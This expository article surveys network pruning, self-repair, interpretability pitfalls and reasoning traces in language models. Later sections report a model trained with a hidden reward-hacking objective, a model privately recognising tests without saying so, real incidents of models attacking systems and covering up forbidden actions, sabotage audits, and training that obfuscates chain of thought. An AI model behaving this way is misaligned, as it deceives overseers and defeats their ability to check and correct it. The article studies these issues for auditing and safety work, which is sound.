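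Duplicate units show why that is a problem. The earlier network computes 3x with two copies of one unit, whose outgoing weights are 1 and 2. When x is 1, the formula gives an increase in squared error of 1 for deleting the first weight and 4 for deleting the second, or 5 in total. Deleting both actually increases it by 9, because the output falls from 3 to 0. But deleting the first and raising the second to 3 adds no error, because the output stays the same.

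Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), accounted for such interactions and adjusted the remaining weights after each deletion. They compared the methods on a nine-weight network that computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In one case, both pruning by size and Le Cun's formula deleted a weight that the network needed, and retraining could not restore perfect performance. Hassibi and Stork's method chose correctly every time. But it needs a number for every pair of weights, about 6.5 million for the digit network and a billion billion for a network with a billion weights.

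Engineers who remove whole layers from language models often use a cruder measure, which is how much each layer changes the direction of its input. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers and passes the list on. If a layer barely changes the list's direction, skipping it should do little harm. For example, adding (0, 1) to (10, 0) turns the list by about 6 degrees, while adding (0, 10) turns it by 45.

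### Lottery tickets

If a network needs only a fraction of its weights, we might expect to be able to train the small version from the start. Early attempts usually gave worse results. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, succeeded by reusing the original starting weights:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights.
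4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values and train again.

They repeated this several times on a small digit-reading network. With 21% of its weights left, the network reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. With 3.6% left, it did about as well as the original. But when they gave the 21% version new random starting weights, that version took 2.5 times as long to learn and was half a percentage point less accurate.

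Frankle and Carbin call these small networks winning tickets, because they happened to start with suitable weights. They conjecture that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible tickets, though they describe this as untested. If they are right, weights that can be removed from the finished network may still have helped training by providing more chances of a good start. This resembles the argument that idle code provides material for evolution.

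Their method also saves no training time, because finding the ticket requires training the full network. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open problems.

### Removing layers from language models

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed the block of layers that changed its input least, then repaired the model with a little extra training. Llama-2-70B could lose up to about half of its layers before its score collapsed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Other models' scores collapsed sooner, after losing about 35% of layers for Mistral 7B and 20% for the Qwen models.

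However, the multiple-choice test missed much of what the deeper layers did. Even after the repair, the model got steadily worse at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) as Gromov and colleagues removed more layers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell with any amount of pruning.

Later layers have less effect partly because the running list of numbers grows in magnitude as each layer adds to it. An addition of magnitude 1 is 10% of a list of magnitude 10, but only 1% of a list of magnitude 100. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models that differed only in their number of layers. They counted a layer as having a small effect if replacing it with a simple linear formula raised the loss by no more than 10%.

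| Layers | Large effect | Small effect | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

The deepest model had 20 extra layers but only six more layers with a large effect, yet the extra layers still improved it. A layer with a small effect by this definition may also be useful, since the linear formula that replaces it still transforms the data.

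Muhtar and colleagues found that layers contributed more when models were trained with stronger weight decay or on longer texts, and when their designs shared parts or used only some of them at a time. Combining such measures raised a 32-layer model's average accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. The number of layers that contribute little therefore depends partly on how engineers build and train the model.

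### Whether newer models use their depth better

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Skipping a layer in the second half of a model had little effect on its predictions for later tokens, but those layers were about as important as earlier ones for predicting the current token. They seem to refine the current prediction more than they produce results for later use.

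Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the point where layers switch from mostly erasing information to mostly strengthening it. They tested 12 models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. On a test of everyday language, the switch came 56% to 69% of the way through the layers in every model. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning used no more of their depth than similar models without that training, and models didn't consistently use more depth on harder problems. The switch came later on two other measures, which the researchers caution were somewhat unstable.

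*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence to the contrary. The models had to work out how two people were related from a chain of two to ten family relationships. In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. This study controlled difficulty more precisely than the earlier ones did, so its test may be better at detecting such differences.

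Removing layers can make a model much worse even when the best ones are chosen. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) grouped layers in pairs and tested about 53,000 pruned versions of four models. For Llama-3.1-8B, they tried every way of removing four pairs, or eight of the 32 layers. The best choice raised perplexity from 13.7 to 33.6. With a quick repair that replaced the missing layers with a linear formula, the lowest perplexity was 22.2.

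Removing two nearby groups together usually did more damage than the two separate removals added up, as with the two copies of unit A. Without the repair, larger removals were therefore best spread across the model. With the repair, it was usually best to remove one long block, sometimes with a second short one, because a single formula could replace the block's combined effect. Which layers seem dispensable therefore depends partly on whether the model is repaired afterward.

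### Reasoning breaks first

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers written by the original models. A Llama model recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks such as maths and programming, where it had to write out a solution.

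Training specifically on school maths problems didn't close the gap:

| Model | Original score on GSM8K | After pruning | Best score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |

Shrestha and colleagues also tested a published model whose developers had removed half its layers and then trained it on about 94 billion tokens. It still scored only about half as high as the original model on these problems. The developers used different methods, so this is weaker evidence about the limits of retraining.

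Long solutions could magnify slight damage. If each step is right 99% of the time, a 100-step solution is entirely right 37% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to 5%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because pruning also damaged single steps. Shrestha and colleagues gave models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing one layer near the middle of the Llama model made it much less accurate. Removing certain layers from other models made them worse at matching brackets in computer code.

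Pruning can also stop a model from benefiting from longer reasoning. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) let models write up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning before answering. After losing two or three layers, Qwen3-8B did much worse on hard maths and science questions, and more reasoning no longer helped much. Another pruned model kept repeating the same deduction. Retraining on up to 10,000 examples helped, but the gap to the original model still widened as the reasoning got longer. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that much more retraining could repair the damage.

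Removing units within layers may harm reasoning less than removing whole layers. *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026) describes a method that keeps every layer and all the attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens. On three reasoning models, it gave higher average accuracy than the other methods tested, for a similar gain in speed. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning depends on middle and deep layers, while shallow layers matter most for retrieving information and predicting likely text.

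### Losses on rare inputs

An average score can hide large losses on a few inputs. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, the loss may be spread evenly, or accuracy may have fallen from 90% to 50% on 5% of the inputs. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano and Ruotsalo (2025) found that pruning older language models concentrated the damage on a subset of inputs, which included many of the examples with the most influence on how well the model handled new data.

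Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, showed that a part that looks redundant on one test can matter on another. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information forward from earlier tokens. They gave each head in GPT-2-XL an on-off switch, then trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. This removed 729 of the 1,200 heads, and perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16.

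But the heads had helped the model recall passages from its training data. Before pruning, it could continue 5,540 passages word for word for 32 tokens, compared with only 473 afterwards. The heads were clearly doing something that the Wikipedia test missed, though less copying may be welcome for privacy or copyright reasons. The choice of heads also mattered for ordinary prediction, since removing 729 at random raised perplexity to about 147. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro got a different set of heads when they used a different test to choose them.

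### Losses in safety behaviour

General tests may also miss changes in how often a model refuses dangerous requests. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), unpruned small language models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts, depending on the model family. With layers removed, they refused only 29% to 51%.

In one case retraining restored the refusals, but only when it included safety examples. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety examples restored both kinds of refusal with only a million tokens. A version retrained without safety examples refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. So refusal can be much easier to restore than reasoning, but engineers have to test whether it has been lost and include safety examples in the retraining.

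Choosing more carefully which parts to remove also helps. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) compared an ordinary pruning method with one that protects the parts most important for refusal. After the ordinary method removed 30% of a Llama 2 model, the model answered 35% of the prompts it should have refused. With the protective method, it answered 22% after the same amount of pruning.

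### Inactive units and idle attention heads

In 2023 Elena Voita and colleagues found that more than 70% of the units in some layers of a language model with 66 billion weights never activated on a large and varied collection of text. An inactive unit outputs zero, so removing these units would not change the model's output on that collection.

Units that never activate on a sample of text might still activate on other text. If a unit activates on one token in ten million, a sample of a million tokens will miss it about 90% of the time.

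An attention head can't switch off in the same way, because the attention it gives to different tokens has to add up to 100%. When no other token is relevant, many heads give nearly all their attention to the first token and take almost nothing from it to add to the running list. A head that looks idle on average may still do something useful on some texts.

This way of doing nothing can make an apparently useless token important. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues studied a way of saving memory by discarding the oldest tokens in a long text. Models failed once the first few tokens were gone, even if those tokens were irrelevant to the current sentence. The heads then had to put the attention they had given those tokens somewhere else. Keeping the first four tokens largely solved the problem.

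### A few critical weights

Networks can tolerate many random changes and still depend heavily on a few weights. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) found that changing the signs of up to 100,000 randomly chosen weights often had little effect on image-recognition networks. But changing the signs of two carefully chosen weights reduced one such network's accuracy by 99.8%. In a reasoning model with 30 billion weights, two such changes reduced accuracy from 78% to 0%.

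Random tests will usually miss such weights. If ten of a network's 25 million weights are critical, changing 100,000 weights at random has only about a 4% chance of hitting any of the ten. Langdon's evolved trees similarly had a small core that mattered and a large surrounding area where changes rarely mattered. Galil and colleagues found that protecting a small fraction of the weights makes a network much more resistant to this kind of attack.

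A network's average robustness doesn't show that any particular weight is safe to remove. It also doesn't show that most weights are useless, because many may each contribute too little to notice until a lot of them are removed.

### What removability proves

If a network keeps its score after losing a part, the remaining parts are enough to produce that score, but the lost part may still have been contributing. Retraining may have rebuilt its function elsewhere, and other parts can sometimes compensate immediately even without retraining.

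As with evolved programs, proving that a part of a language model is useless requires an argument that covers every possible input, and for most parts researchers have only test results. If removing a part reliably lowers scores on even one kind of input, that part does something, no matter how good the scores are on other inputs.

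## Backup parts, dormant directions and hidden behaviour in trained networks

Removing a part that a network uses can have no effect, because another part takes over. This is a problem for researchers who study how networks work, since removing parts, or ablation, is one of their main tools. An intervention can also make an unused part look important.

### Two parts that can each supply the answer

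Suppose a network should output 3x when x is positive. Unit A computes 3x, and unit B, in the next layer, computes whatever is missing:

```
A      = 3 × max(0, x)
B      = max(0, 3 × x − A)
output = A + B
```

For x = 2, ablation gives these results:

| Removed | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the units one at a time suggests that the network needs neither unit. In the earlier network with two copies of one unit, removing either copy did change the output.

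B is also hard to tell from a useless unit. It outputs zero on every input, so the output-matching method for simplifying evolved trees would delete it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that a dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activity, slope and effect when removed alone. To tell them apart, researchers have to remove the main part first.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

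The best-studied real case of backup parts is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how it completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying that puts the right name in the output, and eight others act as backups.

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Gong and colleagues found that the right name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing the three main heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

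Finding such groups by trial and error quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from main heads that researchers have already identified. They remove those heads, then measure how much more each remaining head matters than before.

This method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Starting by removing three different heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general. The method requires knowing which main part to remove.

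### Self-repair in larger models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They disrupted one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt.

Disrupting an attention layer often caused a later attention layer to add more to the score of the model's original answer. Some late layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and these lowered it less after the disruption. When the disruption was in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

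An earlier explanation for backups was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so it isn't a necessary cause. They conjectured that gradient descent might occasionally break parts of a network during training, which would favour networks with backups. This would resemble the protection theory of bloat, with training steps causing the damage instead of crossover.

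In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models running on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3. They found this self-repair in several model families, mainly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

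Part of the repair is a side effect of the model dividing its running list of numbers by the list's overall size before making its prediction. Removing a head usually makes the list smaller, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. For example, if the right token's score is 10 and a head supplies 0.5 of it, removing the head leaves 9.5. If the division then makes everything 2% larger, the score is 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers, though they consider the figure rough.

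Another part comes from neurons that counteract earlier parts of the network. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The score falls by only 0.3, although nothing has taken over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often did much of this counteracting.

They also suggested that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first one to do it leaves nothing for the others to do. GPT-2's backup heads fit this idea, because they copy names in other texts and start doing so in the Mary and John task if they receive the input that the main heads normally get. So they are ordinary working parts that are inactive on this task. But Rushing and Nanda note that some basic types of head don't seem to have backups.

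### Opposition in the intact model

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that it does. In this account, self-repair happens when parts that were already opposing a signal stop because the signal has disappeared. Ordinary ablation can't test this well because it only compares the network with and without a part. Ahmad and colleagues instead changed the signal from one or two important neurons in steps while four models judged whether statements were true or false.

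A backup that switches on only after a large loss should do nothing while the loss is small, then respond suddenly as it grows. A part that always counteracts a fixed share of the signal should respond in proportion to the loss. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the loss, and 52 of those worked against the signal.

A proportional response doesn't rule out a backup, though, because unit B in the earlier example would also supply half the answer if A fell to half strength. Better evidence against one is that some of the components lowered the right answer's score in the intact models, whereas B contributes nothing until A weakens. Ahmad and colleagues got similar results for seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name task. But most of their evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and from components they chose for outputs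 that favoured or suppressed words about truth, so self-repair may work differently in other tasks and components.

Parts of a network often oppose each other even when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running list. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, especially in the first two thirds of the model. The average similarity in direction was about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). If two additions are equally large, a similarity of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first.

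The pattern was absent early in training and later grew stronger despite weight decay, so it is unlikely to be left over from the random starting weights. Because of the pattern, a feature found in one layer's output may be partly gone one layer later. GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show the pattern, so these corrections can't be the only source of self-repair.

Self-repair may also be weaker in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested six models of different sizes that had trained on the same data. In each, they removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits to the margin in the name task:

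| Model size | Contribution removed | Restored by the rest of the model | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million weights | 0.5 | About 0.55 | None |
| 12 billion weights | 0.5 | About 0.12 | About 0.38 |

In the smaller model, heads that suppress the leading answer normally reduced that answer's margin by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger model, so the smaller model had more suppression to lift when a part was removed. Other heads also compensated less in the larger model. Gupta and colleagues conclude that compression that does little harm to a small model may do much more to a large one. Results from GPT-2 may therefore overstate how well current models compensate for missing parts.

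These findings explain much of self-repair without assuming that training favours backups because they protect the network. Self-repair is therefore only weak evidence that networks accumulate protective structure as evolved programs do.

### Directions the network doesn't use

Researchers often look for information in a network using activation patching, which copies internal values from a run on one input into a run on another. If the output changes to match the first input, the copied values seem to carry the relevant information. Information can be spread over several units, so researchers may copy only a direction, which is a fixed mixture of units.

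Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong with a network of three hidden units:

```
h1 = x
h2 = 0
h3 = x
output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3
```

The network outputs x, which reaches the output only through h3. Nothing uses h1, and h2 is always zero. We can run the network on x = 1 and copy in the average of h1 and h2 from a run on x = 5. That average is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so copying it adds 2 to both h1 and h2.

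| Copied from the run on x = 5 | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| An equal mixture of h1 and h2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| The full values of h1 and h2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mixture changes the output exactly as h3 does, although the network doesn't use the mixture to compute x. The information comes from h1, and the patch moves it into h2, whose connection to the output normally carries nothing. The branch 0 × (y − 7) in the earlier tree is a similar unused path.

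Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2's name task. According to figures quoted in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching the direction reduced the margin by 46.7%, while patching the layer's entire output increased it by 8%. One check is to remove the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and patch again. In the three-unit network, this leaves only h2, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears.

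In 2024 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it covered explanations researchers would want to accept. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions.

The patches do change the output, but researchers still disagree about what this reveals about the network when nobody patches it. *Whose Effect Is It?* again treats the GPT-2 effect as one that the network doesn't normally produce. But it points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine had a larger effect than patching everything at the same location. A mismatch between the two kinds of patch therefore doesn't prove an illusion by itself, but is a reason for further checks. Keeping the patch small doesn't solve the problem either, since a patch no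 larger than the natural difference between two inputs can still activate a dormant pathway.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several interpretability methods, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper compares this to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Running the same interpretability method on a random network is therefore a useful control.

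### Searching for a planted objective

Some behaviour is hard to find because ordinary tests don't trigger it. Researchers test whether audits can uncover such behaviour by planting it in a model and asking others to look for it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective. The model first learned about mistakes in the automated systems that score models' answers during training, then learned to exploit some of them. One supposed mistake was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model also exploited other mistakes described in its training, though it had never been rewarded for exploiting them.

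Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed to find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into simpler features.

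The result suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show which kind of access matters. The training data included documents about the scoring mistakes, so a team could get important clues without understanding the network. The restricted group had only one team, so skill or luck could also have affected the result.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. AI agents that used these descriptions were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents with other tools, and they could sometimes succeed without the misaligned model's training data.

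Anthropic also used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its answers. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that every description is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main cases with other methods.

Auditors who have an earlier version of a model can look for what changed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons in models before and after extra training that gave the models hidden behaviours. The comparison helped an auditor find those behaviours, some of which appeared only in response to a trigger. The extra training mostly reused functions the neurons already had, so an auditor who looked only for new parts could miss the change.

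In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-deployment audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. Open sabotage should be easier to detect than hidden behaviour. Planted behaviour can also survive later training, or appear only after someone compresses the model.

### Hidden behaviour that nobody planted

Planting a behaviour in a network is convenient because researchers can then check whether an audit found it. But finding planted behaviour doesn't show how often hidden behaviour arises by accident. Behaviour planted through a short period of special training may also leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training.

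There is some evidence that functions can stay hidden in a network without anyone intending it. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, in the pruning experiments on GPT-2-XL, heads that seemed unnecessary for predicting Wikipedia text helped the model recite memorised passages.

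In both cases, researchers knew what to look for. Neither case shows that ordinary training often produces an unwanted objective that stays dormant until a rare input activates it. There is little evidence on how common such objectives are, and an audit that finds none can't settle the question, because it may have missed the inputs that activate them.

### Splitting a network's weights into working parts

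Some researchers try to identify a network's working parts directly, instead of removing parts and watching what happens. One approach, parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a form of it based on attribution, an estimate of how much each part contributes to an output. The method aims to describe the network's behaviour on each input as briefly as possible, using few components and keeping them simple.

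Take a network with two weights, 3 and 5, that computes 3x for one output and 5y for another. In each input, either x or y is zero. Two of the possible ways to split the weights are:

| Split | Components needed when y is zero | Components needed when x is zero |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 5) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 5) and (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |

The first split is better because each input needs only one component, and each component does one job. If the network also had an idle weight, the method could put it in a component that no input needs. A dormant backup might end up there too, because no input needs it while the network is intact.

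The original method needs a lot of memory and computation because each component contains a number for every weight in the network. Splitting a network of a billion weights into 1,000 components would take a trillion numbers. The first tests therefore used small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. A later version, stochastic parameter decomposition, needs less memory and computation because it uses simpler components within each layer.

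### Training networks with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a network with fewer connections to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training, then looked for the smallest part of the network that could do each of several simple tasks.

The working parts of these sparse networks had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary, dense networks with a similar loss. Gao and colleagues also removed the working part and left everything else in place. Performance fell sharply, so the rest of the network could not fully replace it. This test matters because a small part can be enough for a task even when the rest of the network contains a backup.

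*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks could be explained individually, far more than in a dense comparison model.

Sparse networks need much more computation than dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them easy to interpret. Understanding a sparse network also doesn't explain how an existing dense model works. To connect the two, they trained the sparse network together with simple conversions between the models' internal activity, so that layers from both could work in combination.

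Some researchers think that ordinary networks are easier to understand than these methods imply. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have understandable roles, even in models with trillions of weights. In one image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were.

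Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. It challenges the view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. But neurons that are easy to understand can still be redundant, like the code in x + (x + x).

### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once described the goal of interpretability as something like a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal how a model works. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that full explanation was no longer the main focus of the company's interpretability team. The team now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

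Part of the reason is that a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to explain completely. Translating internal activity into text has been more practical, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this in monitors for its deployed models. Lindsey cautions that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Such tools are also more urgently needed now. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so their text may reveal less about what they are doing. Models have also misbehaved in real incidents, including by attacking computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what caused a particular action, which may not require explaining the whole network.

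Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress.

Idle structure is less of an obstacle for a monitor, which can detect a warning sign without determining which weights are unnecessary. But a monitor that reads internal activity can detect a dormant behaviour only once something activates it. Finding it earlier requires test inputs that trigger it or a method that examines the weights.

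## Useless text in the reasoning of language models

Many language models write a reasoning trace before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. A trace has no fixed length, so in principle it can fill up with useless material, as evolved programs do, although the network that writes it can't grow. People read traces to check what a model is doing, so it matters whether the text is related to the answer.

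### How rewards preserve useless text

In a common form of this training, the model makes several attempts at the same question. Training then makes every token in the better attempts more likely and every token in the worse ones less likely, whether or not it contributed to the answer.

Suppose the reward follows a secret rule, which is to approve loans for Canadians and reject them for Americans. A model might make these four attempts at one Canadian's application:

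| Reasoning | Decision | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the applicant's degree | Approve | 1 | +0.5 |
| Praises the applicant's degree | Approve | 1 | +0.5 |
| Praises the applicant's degree | Reject | 0 | −0.5 |
| Worries about the applicant's debts | Reject | 0 | −0.5 |

The text about the degree gets a total of +0.5 and the text about debts gets −0.5, though neither is relevant to the rule. Once all the attempts reach the right decision, their rewards are equal, so training on the answer no longer changes the text.

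This resembles hitchhiking in genetic programming. There is little opportunity for hitchhiking among a network's weights, but here a single reward covers a whole attempt, so training can reinforce useless text along with useful text. Over many attempts, training should reinforce text unrelated to success about as often as it discourages it, so the amount of such text would drift rather than grow steadily.

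In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph (2025) argues that reasoning traces often contain text that accompanied success during training without causing it. Some of this text may once have been useful. If a model first solves a task by writing out the steps and later learns to find the answer internally, the written steps no longer raise the reward, but nothing removes them. Biddulph calls such text vestigial, like an organ that has lost its function.

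Some evidence comes from experiments in which Andy Arditi and colleagues trained models on various loan rules. Training made a model mention the relevant fact more often if, before training, such mentions had tended to accompany correct decisions, and less often if they had tended to accompany wrong ones. For example, a model that mentions net income will usually decide correctly if the rule is to approve applicants whose net income is positive, but if the rule is to approve those whose net income is negative, it will usually favour the wrong applicants. In the second case, training favours reasoning traces that omit income or treat it as unimportant, even as the model learns the rule.

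Rewards can also shape the reasoning trace when the scoring system has no access to it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can make its reasoning look safe too. One reason is that safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training rewards both.

### Making the model answer at once

If the reasoning is vestigial, a trained model should do nearly as well without it. Arditi tested this on a loan model by forcing it to give its decision immediately:

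| Condition | Decisions that matched the trained rule |
|---|---|
| The model reasons first | 99.5% |
| The model decides at once, but its instructions still ask for reasoning | 73.6% |
| The model decides at once, and its instructions ask only for a decision | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the model mostly does not need its reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. Changing the instructions recovered almost 8 percentage points, so the format clearly matters. But the remaining gap of 18 points is large for a choice between two options. If guesses match the rule half the time, a model that can determine the answer without the trace in 63% of cases and guesses in the rest would score about 81%. If that is how the model reached its score, the trace made a difference in more than a third of cases.

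Biddulph suggests in a footnote that the trace could also encode the decision in text that looks irrelevant. A model might praise the degree whenever the applicant is Canadian, then approve the application because of that praise. Giving the model a trace from another application would help to test this, because the decision should change if it depends on such text.

### A score for how much the reasoning matters

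Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much the answer depends on the trace. They cut the trace off after the first token, then after the second, and so on. Each time, they made the model answer and recorded the probability it gave to its original final answer. The causal importance score is the average distance between these probabilities and the one after the full trace:

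```
score    = average of JS(p_k, p_T) for k = 1 to T
JS(p, q) = H((p + q) / 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2
H(p)     = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log (1 − p)
```

T is the number of tokens in the trace, and p_k is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0, when the probabilities are equal, to 1, when one is 0 and the other is 1.

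Suppose the question is "Double 17, add 8, and halve the result", and the trace consists of three tokens: 34, 42 and 21. The table compares a model that needs the trace with one that nearly knows the answer from the start:

| Trace so far | Probability of 21 if the model needs the trace | Distance from final probability | Probability of 21 if it nearly knows the answer | Distance from final probability |
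|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.014 |
| 34, 42 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| 34, 42, 21 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.18** | | **0.006** |

Both models write the same correct reasoning, but the first has a score about 30 times as high.

Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on each of 40 puzzle and maths tasks, rewarding only the answers. The score fell during training for 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 for 18.

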